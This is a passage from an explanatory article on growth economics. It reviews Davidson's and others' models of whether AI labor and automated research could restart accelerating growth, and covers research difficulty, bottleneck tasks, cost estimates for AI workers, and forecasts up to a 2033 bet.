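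The table applies the condition to four values of φ_A. A positive result means that growth accelerates.

| φ_A | Where the value comes from | Capital and labor accumulable (0.9) | Only capital accumulable (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | American research data, 1930–2015 | +0.60 | −1.40 |
| −1.3 | Davidson's estimate from world data since 1000 CE | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| −0.5 | Roodman's illustration, based on Chad Jones's model | +0.85 | +0.10 |
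| 0.2 | Roodman's estimate from world data since 10,000 BCE | +0.92 | +0.52 |

When labor is accumulable, growth accelerates in every row, and would for any φ_A above −9. Davidson concludes that research getting harder probably did not end the acceleration by itself, and that the demographic transition was the crucial change.

The last column makes that conclusion less secure. With capital alone, growth still accelerates if φ_A is above about −0.67, as it is in two of the four rows. Roodman's estimate of 0.2 (standard error 0.18) is well above this threshold. If that estimate held in modern times, growth in the richest countries should have kept accelerating after 1900 despite falling birth rates, but it did not. Davidson takes this as strong evidence that such a high value is wrong for the modern economy. He suggests the estimate may include the effects of one-off changes, such as better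 research institutions, which made progress look easier than it was.

His own estimate of −1.3 is below the threshold, but Roodman's method of calculating φ_A from world output assumes that all inputs except land are accumulable. On Davidson's account, this stopped being true of labor in the richest countries around 1880. If falling birth rates held back growth after that, their effect would appear in the calculation as research becoming harder, making φ_A too low. The value of −3 is better evidence because it comes from direct data on research spending, but it covers only one country since 1930.

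In Roodman's model, the acceleration ended because labor stopped growing in response to rising output and research was too hard for capital alone to sustain the feedback loop. Davidson has a good case that the change in labor was necessary. Whether it was also sufficient depends on how hard research already was in 1880, which nobody has measured. In the models of Kremer and Chad Jones, which leave out capital, the change in labor is sufficient whenever φ is below 1.

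### Steady growth from ever more researchers

If the loop broke, why did income per person in the richest countries go on growing at about 2% a year? Davidson's preferred answer is semi-endogenous growth, a theory that Chad Jones developed in the 1990s. Ideas become harder to find, but the number of researchers keeps rising, and the two trends roughly cancel out. In the notation of Kremer's model, technology settles into a steady growth rate of

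λ × (growth rate of the number of researchers) ÷ (1 − φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, the number of researchers must grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If that number stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

This theory is attractive because it can produce steady growth for any φ below 1. Most other theories that try to explain technological progress produce steady growth only if some parameter has one exact value. If the parameter is slightly higher, growth heads toward infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades away. Davidson found one recent exception, a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly. But that model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the dominance of a few large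 firms in many markets. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income.

Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person stayed steady, which is awkward for this view. The theory can accommodate this because a growing share of people went into research and more countries began contributing ideas. But the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population.

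World population is now growing by about 1% a year, and even in the United Nations' high projection that rate falls to 0.7% by 2100. With φ = −2.1 and a constant share of people in research, population growth of 0.7% would sustain technological growth of only about 0.2% a year. Davidson therefore thinks that, without AI able to replace human workers, growth this century is more likely to slow than to continue at its recent pace.

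## How AI labor could restart the loop

Davidson imagines Google announcing tomorrow that it has built AI robots that can do any task a human worker can, for less money. Total labor would then be human labor plus AI labor, and people could spend output on building more AI workers, just as they spend it on machines, so labor would be accumulable again. In Roodman's model, this raises the combined exponent of capital and accumulable labor from 0.4 back to 0.9, which is enough for growth to accelerate even on the most pessimistic estimate of how hard research has become. Davidson calls the scenario an extreme fiction, but uses it because it is concrete and easy to put into growth models.

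The robots can also count as capital. Extra laptops add little to output once every worker has one, but if AI could do the workers' jobs, extra machines would keep adding to output.

### How far the comparison with past populations goes

With AI labor, more output would again pay for more workers, who would have more ideas. In the past, extra food led to population growth without anyone planning it. The number of AI workers will grow only if their owners invest in them instead of consuming, and owners will do that only if an AI worker earns more than it costs.

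The comparison also assumes that AI workers can do research. Anyone in a growing population might have a useful idea, but robots that could only assemble cars would raise output without inventing anything. Copies of a single AI system might have the same ideas, so doubling their number might not double discoveries.

The AI workforce could grow much faster than the human one. World population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, while copying a trained AI system takes almost no time. Each copy still needs chips and electricity, but the supply of chips is growing quickly. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better software can also let the same chips run more AI workers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares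 these efficiency gains to population growth. Without such gains, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of AI researchers, and progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

### What machines would have to do

Davidson adapts a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones in which both production and research use capital:

output: Y = A^η·K^α × (labor and land)

new technology per year: A^φ·K^β × (labor and land)

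K is capital, and α and β are its exponents in production and research. A is technology, η is its effect on output, and φ again describes how hard research is.

Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by η% at first, and people invest part of the gain, until capital and output are both η/(1 − α)% higher. The extra capital raises research input by ηβ/(1 − α)%. To keep technology growing at the same percentage rate, research input has to rise by (1 − φ)%. Growth therefore accelerates if

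ηβ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

With η = 1 and φ = −2, close to the estimate from American research data, the right-hand side is 3. If capital's share is 40% in both production and research, the left-hand side is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and growth does not accelerate. If machines do all the work and land and other fixed inputs have a 10% share, α and β are both 0.9 and the left-hand side is 9. (Davidson's report prints "α + β = 0.9" at this point, but its result of 9 requires each exponent to be 0.9.)

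Davidson thinks the economy could reach the tipping point, a capital share of 75%, by 2100. But he reports that the share rose by only 5% in 20 years. At that pace, it would take more than a century to rise from 40% to 75%, so reaching the tipping point this century depends on AI greatly speeding up automation.

It also matters which work the machines take over. The table assumes that people remain essential wherever machines cannot fully replace them.

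| Where machines can fully replace people | Without fixed inputs, growth accelerates if | With a 10% share for fixed inputs and φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | φ is above 1 | No acceleration |
| Research only | φ is above 0 | No acceleration |
| Production only | technology keeps improving | One-time rise in growth |
| Both | φ has any value | Acceleration |

Automating research alone is therefore not enough if φ is negative. Davidson gives two main replies. First, automated researchers could work out how to automate production. Second, research may be much easier in the fields that matter most for building AI workers. He cites estimates of φ of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine learning software. These estimates are direct evidence for the second reply, while the first assumes that more research can solve whatever still makes production depend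 on people. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature on full automation, likewise conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not.

### Accelerating growth and 30% growth

Growth can jump above 30% a year without continuing to accelerate, and it can accelerate for a long time while staying far below 30%. Davidson describes a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which replacing all labor with computers raises growth once, from 4.3% to 45% a year, because computers improve so quickly.

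When machines do all the work and technology stands still, the growth rate is

saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, 30% annual growth requires annual output of 1.4 times the capital stock. Annual output in the United States is well under half of its capital stock. The country could save more, but even an economy that reinvested all its output would need to produce 0.35 times its capital stock each year.

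AI workers could raise this ratio if they were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap they would have to be. In their model, which has no technological progress and no fixed inputs, growth exceeds 30% if adding an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

An AI worker would cost an estimated $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a best guess of the computing power of a human brain. At that price, 165 million AI workers, as many as the whole American labor force, would cost about $2.5 trillion, which is small compared with the country's $70 trillion capital stock. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough for 30% growth. If AI workers cost $150,000 each, people would have to save everything they produced for the same growth. The estimate assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain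 does, and that an AI worker is as productive as an average American worker, including at physical work.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. By the formula above, this would require output of about 4.2 times the capital stock at a saving rate of 25%. Growth that fast therefore needs capital that is much more productive, a much higher saving rate, or both.

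### Tasks that only people can do

Aghion and his coauthors argued in 2017 that a few essential tasks could hold back the whole economy. If machines make unlimited bread and cheese but people have to assemble the sandwiches, output depends on how fast people work. This could explain why a century of automation has not raised growth.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones estimated that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that, on a standard assumption, output would quadruple. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At Davidson's value of 2/3, unlimited output in a share x of tasks multiplies total output by 1/(1 − x)². Benjamin Jones's result implies a σ of about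 0.37.

Even a fourfold rise equals only about five years of growth at 30%, and Davidson's definition in Appendix G requires more than ten. Sustaining that growth for that long would require unlimited output in about 73% of tasks at his value of σ. These figures apply if the amount of work done in the other tasks stays fixed. If displaced workers moved into those tasks and doubled it, total output would double again.

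Davidson accepts that a fixed set of manual tasks would eventually bring growth back down. Explosive growth could happen before then, while those tasks were still a small part of GDP. Growth could also keep accelerating without full automation if machines took over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year. He also thinks full automation is possible, because human abilities are finite and machines that matched all of them could learn new tasks as fast as people do.

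People may still prefer human carers, athletes or priests. Davidson doubts that this would stop explosive growth, since a single group without such preferences could grow explosively. For these preferences to stop it in the model by Aghion and his coauthors, spending on everything else, including weapons and control of resources, would also have to shrink toward zero as a share of GDP. Davidson finds it unlikely that every country would let that happen.

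### Physical limits and political resistance

Replacing every worker may not be enough either. Benjamin Jones points out that more self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Large gains would require inventing and building new ways to travel. Research could also be delayed. For example, an AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait years for one. Pilots, doctors, unionized government workers and airplane owners would also try to block changes that made their skills or assets worthless.

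Davidson replied that large gains might not require much new infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about 100-fold, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. This seems optimistic, since rich people's spending includes large houses and personal service that somebody would have to provide. Benjamin Jones correctly answered that catching up with rich countries is also different from the ideas feedback loop, which depends on new technology. He added that poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix these. Davidson pointed to skilled migrants, who often earn high salaries in poor countries, as a sign that a shortage of skills also matters.

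Davidson also suggested that AI could give workers expert guidance while they work. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI direction could double the productivity of individual manual workers, triple output through better-run organizations, and double it again by moving more people into manual work. Together, these would raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced manual workers. The three factors are rough guesses, and even a tenfold rise is less than ten years of 30% growth would produce.

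On political resistance, Davidson argued that if one region allowed full automation, it would grow explosively and others would follow or fall behind. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly think regulation could prevent explosive growth but would probably need lasting global coordination. But a single region would still need chips, materials and energy. Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* named energy, chip supply and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers as limits on growth.

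Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and found none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against confidence in that figure because it comes from extending economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Open Philanthropy supported their work and Davidson commented on it, so their review is not a fully independent check on his work.

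### What newer models add

Several newer models also describe how automation spreads. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates investment in computing power, the automation of tasks and economic growth together. It includes the cost of expanding investment quickly, and users can change its assumptions.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used American data to estimate how much essential tasks slow growth. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic." They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

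If automation continues its historical pattern, their model predicts that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, it predicts infinite output around 2060. Both simulations include a feedback loop between ideas and automation, but output explodes only when machines take over the last essential tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) likewise concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of essential tasks.

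In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a much lower threshold for explosive growth than in Davidson's 2021 model. In their column on the paper, they say automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. In the 2021 model, a rise in capital's share from 40% to 75% meant automating about 58% of the work people do. One reason for the difference is that the new model treats research on chips and algorithms separately. Chip research has faced much milder diminishing returns than other research, so automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

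The 13% figure also assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, which Jones and Tonetti deny. Davidson and his coauthors agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to explode. In another calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how quickly automation will spread to the hardest tasks, which neither can determine from past data.

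### Davidson's probabilities and the evidence so far

In 2021, Davidson gave a 45% chance that a "virtual worker," AI able to do anything a top human worker can do remotely, would exist by 2080. He expected such AI to lead quickly to capable robots. He gave an 80% chance that AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which together give 60%. Multiplying this by 45% gives 27%. A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point, and he rounded the total to a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

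Davidson didn't consider these numbers stable. He wrote that on another day his overall figure might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%, and that he had done very little research on bottlenecks. In the main text, he commits only to more than 10%. The outcome he considered most likely, at 40%, was that growth in income per person would slow to below 1.5% a year.

His later estimates concern the speed of AI progress rather than growth in GWP. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would speed up software progress enough to compress more than three years of AI progress into one. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, where Davidson now works, gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. *What if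 automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that each doubling of research effort has produced 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in AI software efficiency. A figure above one means that progress would accelerate once AI does all the research, if nothing else slows it.

AI already does part of this work. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the productivity gains from automating AI research are still too small to start a self-sustaining acceleration, but newer systems are probably getting close to that point.

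Signs of explosive growth should appear in particular sectors, and in figures such as capital's share of income, before they appear in GDP. Davidson describes seven tests that William Nordhaus ran for such signs, using American data up to about 2014. Five suggested that the economy was not moving toward explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that growth would explode only around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that growth would explode by 2040, but not to rule it out in the second half of the century. The data also end well before today's AI systems appeared.

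In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They win $240,000 if it does, and otherwise lose $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The bet breaks even on average for both sides if the chance of such growth is 20%.
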